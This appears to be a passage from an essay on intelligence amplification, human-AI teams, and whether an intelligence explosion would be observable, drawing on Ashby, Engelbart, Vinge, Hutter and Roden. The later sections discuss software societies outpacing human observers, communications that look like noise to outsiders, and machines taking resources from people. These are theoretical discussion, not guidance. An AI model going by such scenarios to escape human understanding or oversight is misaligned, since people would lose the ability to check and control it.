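Intelligence amplification means using technology to raise the intelligence of existing people. If their intelligence also grew with computing power, people would find it easier to keep up with rapidly improving machines. The compute-based definition allows for this, because an agent can be a person, or a person together with a machine. But anyone who applies the definition this way must decide how much of the machine counts as part of the person.

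### Ashby's amplifier and Engelbart's system

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, noted that tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He concluded that human intellect is as limited as human muscle. People overcame the limits of muscle by controlling engines. A workman who controls a thousand horsepower supplies only about a tenth of one horsepower himself, so the engine multiplies his power by 10,000. Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. However, IQ can't be multiplied this way, because it ranks people against one another and has no meaningful zero.

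Ashby's account of how a little intelligence could control a lot is more useful. He treats solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possibilities. If he decides which of two plumbers to phone, he makes a 1-bit choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. Ashby's 1-bit choice has directed a 15.6-bit selection, although looking up a name takes little intelligence. The machine he proposed would search for solutions by itself once its designer had specified the goal, so his paper anticipates AI as much as intelligence amplification.

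In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart adopted Ashby's term. He had rejected it at first because he had no plan to raise anyone's native intelligence, but he later decided that the amplified intelligence belongs to a whole system of a trained person, language, methods and physical tools. To see how much the tools matter, his team tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, larger and less precise. Engelbart argued that if people with brains as good as ours had only ever had such pencils, the effort would have discouraged long calculations and carefully reasoned written arguments.

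### Vinge's case for amplification

Three decades later, Vinge argued that amplification is probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He reasoned that the hardest design problems are already solved in the human brain, so extending it should be easier than working out what people are and then building a machine to match. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

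Vinge suggested projects for each form of amplification. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments and designing programs that take guidance from their users as well as advising them. He wanted network software that would make a group of people more effective than its members. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might lead to a singularity before anything else. He recommended that work on direct interfaces start with artificial limbs connected to nerves. He also suggested giving animal embryos access to computers while their brains were still forming, which might eventually produce animals with extra senses.

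His argument that amplification is easier has weakened since then, because developers built capable language models without first working out what people are. But the models learned mostly from text that people wrote, so AI has also built on solutions that human minds had already found.

Biological improvement fits the compute-based definition least well. A drug that improved memory would raise intelligence without adding computing power outside the brain, so it wouldn't move anyone along the horizontal axis. Hutter also thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering.

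### A person and a machine as one agent

For a person working with a machine, M(C) is the best the two can do together, and C counts only the machine's computing power. When C is zero, M(C) is the person's unaided level. If the person can always tell whose answer is better, the pair never does worse than the better of the two would alone.

Suppose the person scores 27 points and adds nothing except this choice. On curve A, machines score below 27 until 10^27 operations, so the pair's score stays at 27 until then and rises by one point per factor of ten afterward. This creates a bend that curve A doesn't have, but it only marks where the machine overtakes this particular person. For someone who scores 25, it would come at 10^25 operations. On curve B, if the steep stretch rises evenly, the pair's score starts to climb at about 1.8 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^24, so pairing a person with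 a machine hides the beginning of the sharp rise.

### Experiments on people working with AI

In practice, people often fail to choose the better answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair beat people alone by 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better. As machines improve, more tasks will fall into the second group.

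Some of the loss occurs in communication. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to identify medical conditions that could explain a described case. Given the full description, three language models from 2024 named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group who mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their answers.

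Doctors benefit more, though they also leave good advice unused. An early trial described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* found that access to GPT-4 raised 50 physicians' diagnostic scores by 2 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. For the 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 to 101 American generalists handling cases that doctors had referred to specialists. The generalists' treatment plans improved but still scored below those of leading models working alone. If the generalists had added the AI's appropriate recommendations that they left out, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their own plans and the AI as they used it.

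Even choosing perfectly between a person's answer and a machine's has a limited effect when the person is rarely right where the machine is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. The AI answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of the people was correct on 49.9%. A rule that chose between them by their confidence reached 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices would have reached about 78%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives a general condition for gains, which depends on how far the two partners' errors coincide as well as on how accurate each is. Current models didn't meet the condition on a range of forecasting tests.

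Conversation with an AI can help people do more than choose between two finished answers. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone answered 55.5% correctly and GPT-4o alone 71%, while people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave fixed advice without conversation, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation wasn't enough in the medical study, possibly in part because its participants had to describe a case in their own words, whereas a multiple-choice question already contains all the necessary information.

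The results of Riedl and Weidmann also suggest that M(C) would be much flatter for the pair than for the machine in the range between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% alone, 32 points below GPT-4o. Working with it raised people's scores by an estimated 16 points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o. A 32-point improvement in the machine therefore improved the pair by only about 8 points, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

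Practice might make it steeper. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers as feedback during the task. When the AI explained its advice, human–AI pairs tended to outperform the better of the two working alone if participants received this feedback, and to do worse if they didn't. But no study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone, and that people who are better at judging what the AI knows are better at working with it.

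### Where the agent ends

If a person's tools count as part of the agent, superhuman intelligence is not new. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* notes that a person with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard to do without them, and calls this greater-than-human intelligence. A person with access to Google has even more. By this standard, Vinge's threshold was crossed thousands of years ago, unless machines have to surpass people who are using their tools, in which case the threshold rises whenever the tools improve.

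Engelbart's analysis suggests a narrower boundary. He distinguishes processes that happen entirely within a person, processes that a tool carries out alone, and composite processes that involve both. A person can be said to gain intelligence when a machine improves the composite processes, because the person still does part of the thinking. If the machine only gets better at what it does alone, the person has a better tool but has not become more intelligent.

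| Case | Who does the added work | What the person gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil and paper | The person, who uses the paper as memory | Intelligence, though the paper adds no computing power |
| Search engine | The machine finds information and the person judges it | Mainly a tool, and some intelligence if the results shape the person's reasoning |
| Directing AI agents | Mostly the agents, while the person sets goals and checks results | A tool, except where the person's guidance improves the result |
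| Implanted interface | Depends on what the implant connects to | A faster link to a tool, or intelligence if brain and machine work through problems together |
| Uploaded mind | The mind itself, which now runs as software | Speed, and intelligence if it uses the added computation well |

A project can change category. When Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, the work was composite. As Claude got ahead of Alpöge near the end, the work became closer to something the tool did alone. The location of the hardware matters less, since an implant that only types letters does the same job inside the skull as a keyboard does outside it.

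The choice of boundary determines whether amplification is a separate route to the singularity. Under the wide boundary, anyone who can give orders to a superhuman machine counts as superhuman, and M(C) for the pair follows M(C) for the machine. Under the narrow boundary, amplification is a separate route, but it requires people to keep contributing to the thinking as machines improve.

### How fast a brain can exchange information

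A direct interface would help most if slow communication between a person and a computer is what limits them. Vinge estimated in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast link without giving up an existing pathway, such as sight, would be far harder.

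Implants since then have mainly restored lost abilities. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of the nerve disease ALS had communicated at 62 words per minute through electrodes in her brain. About a quarter of the words were wrong when she used a large vocabulary. At six characters per word and roughly one bit of information per character, 62 words per minute is about 6 bits per second. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute, so the implant restored much of her lost ability but was still slower than healthy speech.

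Even with a much faster link, the brain would still have to make sense of what it received. If each of the 17 million lines in the first Riemann proof has 40 characters of 8 bits each, sending the whole proof would take 1.7 years at 100 bits per second. At a million bits per second it would take an hour and a half, but nobody would understand the proof in that time.

### Hutter's objection about the bounded brain

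Hutter argues that the capacity of a biological brain is limited, even with a direct link to a computer. A technologically extended brain could undergo an intelligence explosion, but the growth would be in its artificial part, which would eventually make the biological part superfluous. He therefore expects amplification through interfaces to work only for a time, until it breaks down or the extended person becomes, in effect, software.

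Arithmetic supports his claim. If a brain and the machine attached to it start with equal computing power, and the machine's grows fourfold a year, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total after five years and about a millionth after ten.

One reply is that a small share of the computation can still have a large influence, as when Ashby's single bit determined which number his secretary looked up. People could keep choosing the goals while machines did nearly all the computation. This would keep people in charge, but it doesn't answer the objection, because choosing a goal doesn't make a person better at achieving it, just as a faster secretary wouldn't have made Ashby more intelligent.

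People might also keep noticing errors that machines miss, which would give the brain a lasting role even if it did very little of the computing. The experiments suggest that this role shrinks as machines improve, since pairs usually do better than the person alone when the person is the stronger partner, and worse than the machine alone when the machine is. They don't show that the role disappears, and better training or interfaces could slow its decline. But a brain that only corrects a machine's remaining errors contributes less and less to any further rise in M(C).

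Another reply, based on Engelbart's view, is that if the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, it doesn't matter which part grows. Hutter could accept this, since he agrees that the extended brain as a whole may explode. Under the compute-based definition, the person and machine together would then undergo a singularity wherever the machine's curve rises sharply above the person's level, but the biological brain would contribute little to it.

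The limit disappears only if the person stops depending on the biological brain. Hutter describes gradual extension as a way of being drawn into the software world, and an uploaded mind would enter it in one step. Such a mind could run on more computing power and revise its own design, so its intelligence could keep rising beyond the point where a biological brain's would stop. Plotting intelligence against computing power cannot determine whether the uploaded mind would still be the same person.

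## Whether the jump is seen by unmodified humans or by upgraded agents

Hutter's "outsiders", unmodified humans who watch at their ordinary pace, would experience a singularity very differently from his "insiders", the uploaded or other software minds that take part. He defines a singularity as infinite change of an "observable" quantity, so it matters whether either group could observe it. He concludes that both might miss an intelligence explosion.

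### What people outside would see

More computing power requires more hardware, which Hutter expects robots in factories to build. The software minds design better computers and better machines to make them, and each round goes faster than the last. People think too slowly to contribute much, so they soon just watch as machines transform matter for reasons people can't understand.

In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes increasingly efficient computers, up to the limit that physics allows. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. Both are happening now, since computers are becoming faster and more numerous.

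During an inward explosion, people could for a while record what the software society did and replay it in slow motion. If the society ran 1,000 times as fast as human life, one day's recording would take 2.7 years to watch at a human pace. The backlog would grow every day, and eventually the recording equipment couldn't keep up either. People could still measure coarse physical properties, such as heat output, but Hutter doubts they would continue to connect these with intelligence. To them the society might resemble a black hole at a safe distance, a curiosity for physicists. The insiders could slow down to talk to people, but he expects this to work only briefly, because a biological brain can absorb only so much.

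He supports this with an argument from information theory. A software society has good reasons to compress its data, because compression saves memory and reveals regularities. Perfectly compressed data have no patterns left, so they look exactly like random noise. So the more intelligent the society becomes, the more it might look like noise from outside.

This argument has a gap, because whether data look like noise depends on who is reading them. A compressed file looks nearly random without the program that unpacks it. People could also test the society without reading its internal traffic, by setting problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a computer can check a proof written in Lean even if no person follows the reasoning. A record of which problems the society solved as its computing power grew would trace part of M(C). But this works only as long as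 the insiders cooperate and people can think of hard enough problems, so it may only delay the outcome that Hutter describes.

In an outward explosion, people compete with the machines for resources and lose. They can flee, but only the speed of light limits how fast the machines expand, so escape eventually becomes impossible. They would certainly notice that something was happening. In Hutter's view, they could observe thinking speed up and perhaps intelligence rise to a certain point. They would not see intelligence go to infinity in either kind of explosion.

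### What a faster society would notice

What the inhabitants of a virtual society see depends on how the society uses its computing power. If all of it goes into speeding up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can observe the outside world, which seems to slow down. At a thousandfold speed-up, a sentence that a person outside speaks in three seconds seems to them to last 50 minutes. People outside would seem slower to them but, as Hutter points out, no less intelligent.

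If the speed grows hyperbolically, a society can live through an endless future in a finite time outside. Suppose its speed is 1/(1 − t) times the human speed, with t in years. It has lived through 2.3 years at t = 0.9, 4.6 years at t = 0.99 and 6.9 years at t = 0.999, and the total grows without limit before one year has passed outside. Hutter notes that a black hole does the reverse. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer sees the astronaut slow down near the horizon and never cross it.

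Infinite speed alone isn't enough to produce an endless future. If the speed is 1/√(1 − t), it also goes to infinity at t = 1, but the insiders would reach that singular date after only two years on their own clocks.

The choice of clock also affects the definition by self-improvement. In Solomonoff's example of AI researchers who speed up their own computers, people outside see the speed reach infinity after four years. On the researchers' clocks, every doubling takes two years, so the speed grows exponentially but never reaches infinity. After ten doublings, 20 years have passed for the researchers and slightly less than four for people outside. Both descriptions are correct, but there is a literal singularity only on the outside clock.

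In practice, the researchers would probably notice that they had sped up. They need new computers from the outside world, and once they run 1,000 times as fast, a factory that takes three months to build takes 250 years of their time. A society can remain unaware of a uniform speed-up only if it is cut off from the outside world, including the supply of hardware that makes the speed-up possible.

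If the society spends its computing power on more inhabitants instead, no individual experiences an intelligence explosion.

The remaining possibility is to give each mind more computing power relative to its surroundings. Hutter expects competition for resources to push such minds towards AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on his intelligence measure. If everyone improves at the same rate, rankings wouldn't reveal the change, because a mind that won half its contests before will still win half. But a mind that failed an examination last year and finds it trivial today has evidence that it has become more intelligent.

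Hutter admits that his cases are caricatures and that a real society would mix faster and slower minds with higher and lower intelligence. He thinks this complicates the analysis without changing his conclusion that an explosion might be unobservable. But a mixture should make an explosion easier to observe, because minds that fell behind could compare themselves with those ahead. His conclusion is therefore strongest for uniform changes in speed and much weaker for rising intelligence.

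### A horizon that moves with the observer

Others had already argued that the singularity depends on the observer. In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon". He wrote that a horizon implies an observer, has many possible points of entry, and is always elusive in its position. He added that nobody had an adequate model of how civilisation was developing, so most people had already reached the point of unpredictability.

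Damien Sullivan, another contributor, argued that progress is bewildering mainly to someone who imagines watching it while standing still. He found it implausible that people who cause the changes, or follow them eagerly, would lose track of them. In the later debate, he added that observers may look at different things. If humans dissolved into a shared pool of thinking abilities, a novelist might be unable to imagine the result, while an economist might record only a modest rise in output.

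Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person continues afterward. One could call a child an enhanced embryo, but he thought the change from one to the other was too great for the metaphor to fit.

Bostrom pointed out in 1997 that if the singularity is the point beyond which prediction is meaningless, it is relative to an observer at a particular moment. It would not occur for an observer who found a way to make some meaningful prediction, even if everything else happened as expected, including immensely accelerated change and an explosion of computing power.

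Kelly goes further in his essay in The Technium, arguing that nobody can perceive such a transition while it is under way. People acquiring language, for example, would have experienced the change as continuous. Only those who have reached the new level have the tools to recognise it, so the break appears in retrospect. This may be true of changes that take many generations, but it is less convincing for a change that takes a few years, since people can remember what they could do before it began.

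Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and has no special point. He compared the singularity to an event horizon, which is hard to see past from outside, though people can still reason about what lies beyond it. He argued that the effect of growth on the world changes along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, again in three doublings, and the consequences were far more transformative.

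The example supports a moving horizon better than a single date. The curve looked the same in both periods but affected a different number of lives. For the few thousand scientists, the transformation may have come a decade earlier.

Altman also writes that the singularity is hard to grasp in advance but will probably feel "impressive but manageable" to live through. He predicts that some people will "plug in" to brain–computer interfaces while many others go on living much as they do now. Those who plug in might well find the change manageable, but that doesn't mean the others will.

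### Following one step behind

Suppose the best agents score 100, 200, 400 and 800 at four successive steps. An unmodified human stays at 100. An upgraded agent gets each improvement one step late. Each ratio is the best agent's score divided by the score of the unmodified human or the upgraded agent.

| Step | Best agent | Unmodified human | Ratio to human | Upgraded agent | Ratio to upgraded agent |
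|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 4 | 200 | 2 |
| 4 | 800 | 100 | 8 | 400 | 2 |

The gap between the unmodified human and the best agent grows at every step, while the best agent's score is never more than twice the upgraded agent's. If an observer can understand agents with up to three times its own score, the unmodified human can no longer understand the best agent from the third step on, but the upgraded agent always can.

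This assumes a scale on which ratios are meaningful, which requires a meaningful zero as well as meaningful differences. Adding 1,000 to every score changes the upgraded agent's ratios to 1, 1.09, 1.17 and 1.29, so it seems to be falling behind after all. It also seems to fall behind on the original scale if we compare differences, since the best agent leads it by 0, 100, 200 and 400 points.

The distance between agents can be measured in computing power, which doesn't depend on the intelligence scale. If each step requires ten times as much computing power as the one before, the best agent at the four steps needs 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much as an agent that matches the unmodified human. It needs 1, 10, 10 and 10 times as much as an agent that matches the upgraded agent, so the upgraded agent does keep up by this measure.

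But intelligence can still jump when the distance in computing power stays constant. The next table applies the same idea to curves A and B, assuming that curve B's steep stretch rises evenly. The unmodified human starts level with the best agent at 10^24 operations. The upgraded agent always has a tenth of the best agent's computing power and makes the best possible use of it.

| Training computation (operations) | Curve A: lead over human | Curve A: lead over upgraded agent | Curve B: lead over human | Curve B: lead over upgraded agent |
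|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1 | 38 | 19 |
| 10^27 | 3 | 1 | 39 | 1 |
| 10^28 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 1 |

On curve A, the human falls steadily behind and the upgraded agent sees nothing unusual. This is Sullivan's point that progress bewilders those who stand still. On curve B, both see the best agent pull away at the same point on the curve. The upgraded agent catches up after the steep stretch, but the human never does. Upgraded agents can therefore also see a sharp rise in M(C), unless they have as much computing power as the best agent and no record of their own past.

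### Whether the onset is the same for everyone

The slope of M(C) is the same for every observer, because the formula depends only on an intelligence score and an amount of computing power. An unmodified human and an upgraded agent will find the onset at the same value of C if they agree on the score, the way of counting C and the threshold for "sharply". In this respect, the compute-based definition has an advantage over definitions that depend on a clock.

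The advantage is complete only if C is a total number of operations. If C is a rate, its value depends on whose clock is used. A society that runs 1,000 times as fast on hardware that is 1,000 times as fast performs the same number of operations per second as before by its own clock. Its members would measure no change in C, while people outside would measure a thousandfold increase. Everyone can agree to use the external clock, but the definition has to state this.

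The word "sharply" is harder to define without referring to an observer, since the curve gives no reason to choose one threshold over another. One possible yardstick is an observer's lifetime. If computing power grows fourfold a year, Curve B's steep stretch takes 3.3 years to cross, or about 4% of an 80-year life. For a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast, the same crossing takes 3,300 subjective years, which hardly seems like a jump. But this yardstick measures how quickly an observer experiences the crossing, and the stretch covers the same range of computing power for both observers.

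The jump can also be measured against an observer's power of discrimination, the smallest difference in intelligence the observer can detect. An observer who can't detect differences smaller than 5 points will notice an improvement on curve A only after computing power has grown 100,000-fold. On the steep stretch of curve B, the same observer will notice one before computing power has doubled.

Discrimination can also have an upper limit. Suppose people can tell agents apart up to a score of 40, but all higher scores look the same to them. On curve B, they see intelligence begin to climb at 10^24 operations and apparently level off at about 9 × 10^24, where the score passes 40. An upgraded agent with a higher limit sees the climb start at the same point but continue to 60, so it disagrees with them only about the height of the jump. If the people's limit were below 22, they would see no jump.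 This matches Hutter's expectation that outsiders will see intelligence rise only up to a certain point, although problems with checkable answers would raise the limit.

A definition can refer to an observer without being subjective. Ultrasound is sound above about 20,000 hertz, roughly the limit of human hearing. Dogs can hear some of it, but it still counts as ultrasound. Similarly, the compute-based definition could call a rise sharp if a tenfold increase in computing power takes agents from the level of an average person to beyond the point where unaided people can tell them apart. Upgraded agents could find that rise on the curve as easily as anyone else, even if nothing special happened to them there.

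The prediction horizon, by contrast, depends on what each observer knows. Naming a standard observer, such as an unmodified human in 2026, would fix its position, but the horizon could still move if that person learned something. An onset on the best-possible curve does not depend on what anyone learns, provided the yardstick stays the same.

The jump can exist for every observer, but its importance may depend on the observer. If it matters because people might no longer understand or control the most capable agents, the right observer is an unmodified human. If it matters because of what agents can accomplish, such as curing a disease, the threshold can refer to the task and needs no observer.

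### The disconnection thesis

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) describes a break between humans and their successors that doesn't depend on what anyone perceives. Roden uses the term Wide Human for the network of people and the technologies, institutions and domesticated animals that depend on them and support them, including things as simple as a toothbrush. The descendants of this network can be biological beings, machines or uploaded minds. According to the thesis, a descendant is posthuman if and only if technical changes have caused it to stop belonging to the network, or it descends from such a being.

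Leaving the network means being able to function and reproduce independently of it. Current AI cannot do this, because people build and maintain it and human-made equipment powers it. Roden compares disconnection to the way a new species separates from an old one. A new species only has to become isolated, and needs no essential property that every member of the old species lacks.

Superior intelligence is one way disconnection could happen, but there are others. Roden imagines descendants who think and communicate without anything like sentences, and so can't take part in human society. They might separate over many lifetimes, and some might keep a limited ability to talk to people. Disconnection can therefore happen gradually, without any sharp rise in M(C). Agents on curve B's steep stretch could also become far more intelligent than people without disconnecting, because they might still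 depend on human power stations.

Roden first defined disconnection differently. *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, the abstract of an earlier version, describes it as the possibility that humans couldn't understand posthuman lives or compare their value with that of human lives. That definition depends on the observer, as a prediction horizon does. The later one depends on what humans' descendants can do by themselves, so an unmodified human and a posthuman could agree that disconnection had happened.

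Prediction still matters in the later version, but it is no longer part of the definition. Roden expects that nobody will be able to predict disconnection from the starting conditions, so people will have to let the process run to learn its result. After seeing one case, they may be able to predict others of the same kind. He also sees no reason to think that posthumans must be incomprehensible to humans. The technology that creates posthumans might also provide interfaces for reaching them.

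His definition also has a vague boundary, because independence comes in degrees. A colony of machines might make its own power and most of its parts but buy a few chips from people each year. Still, an engineer could list what the colony needs from outside, but it is much less clear how to measure whether people have stopped understanding it.

### A jump that nobody perceives

Hutter compares the unobserved explosion to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. The usual answer is that it depends on whether "sound" means the vibration of the air or the experience of hearing it. A rise in M(C) is like the vibration, because it counts as a singularity under the compute-based definition whether or not anyone notices. A prediction horizon is more like the experience, because it needs someone whose predictions fail.

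Hutter's own definition falls between the two. A quantity can be observable even if nobody observes it, like the temperature of a locked room. Computing power is clearly observable in this sense. Intelligence is observable only if some test could in principle detect its rise, which is why Hutter thinks that progress on the question requires a clearer account of what intelligence is.

An explosion that nobody recognises could still have large effects. Vinge thought that people might mistake a superhuman creation for another force of nature. An antibiotic kills bacteria whether or not they can detect the intelligence of the people who designed it. Similarly, people in the path of an outward explosion would lose their resources whatever they believed about its cause. An inward explosion could be harmless if the society stayed sealed off and used no more matter or energy than before. Its members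 might become far more intelligent than any human, while outsiders might notice only that its electricity use stayed steady.
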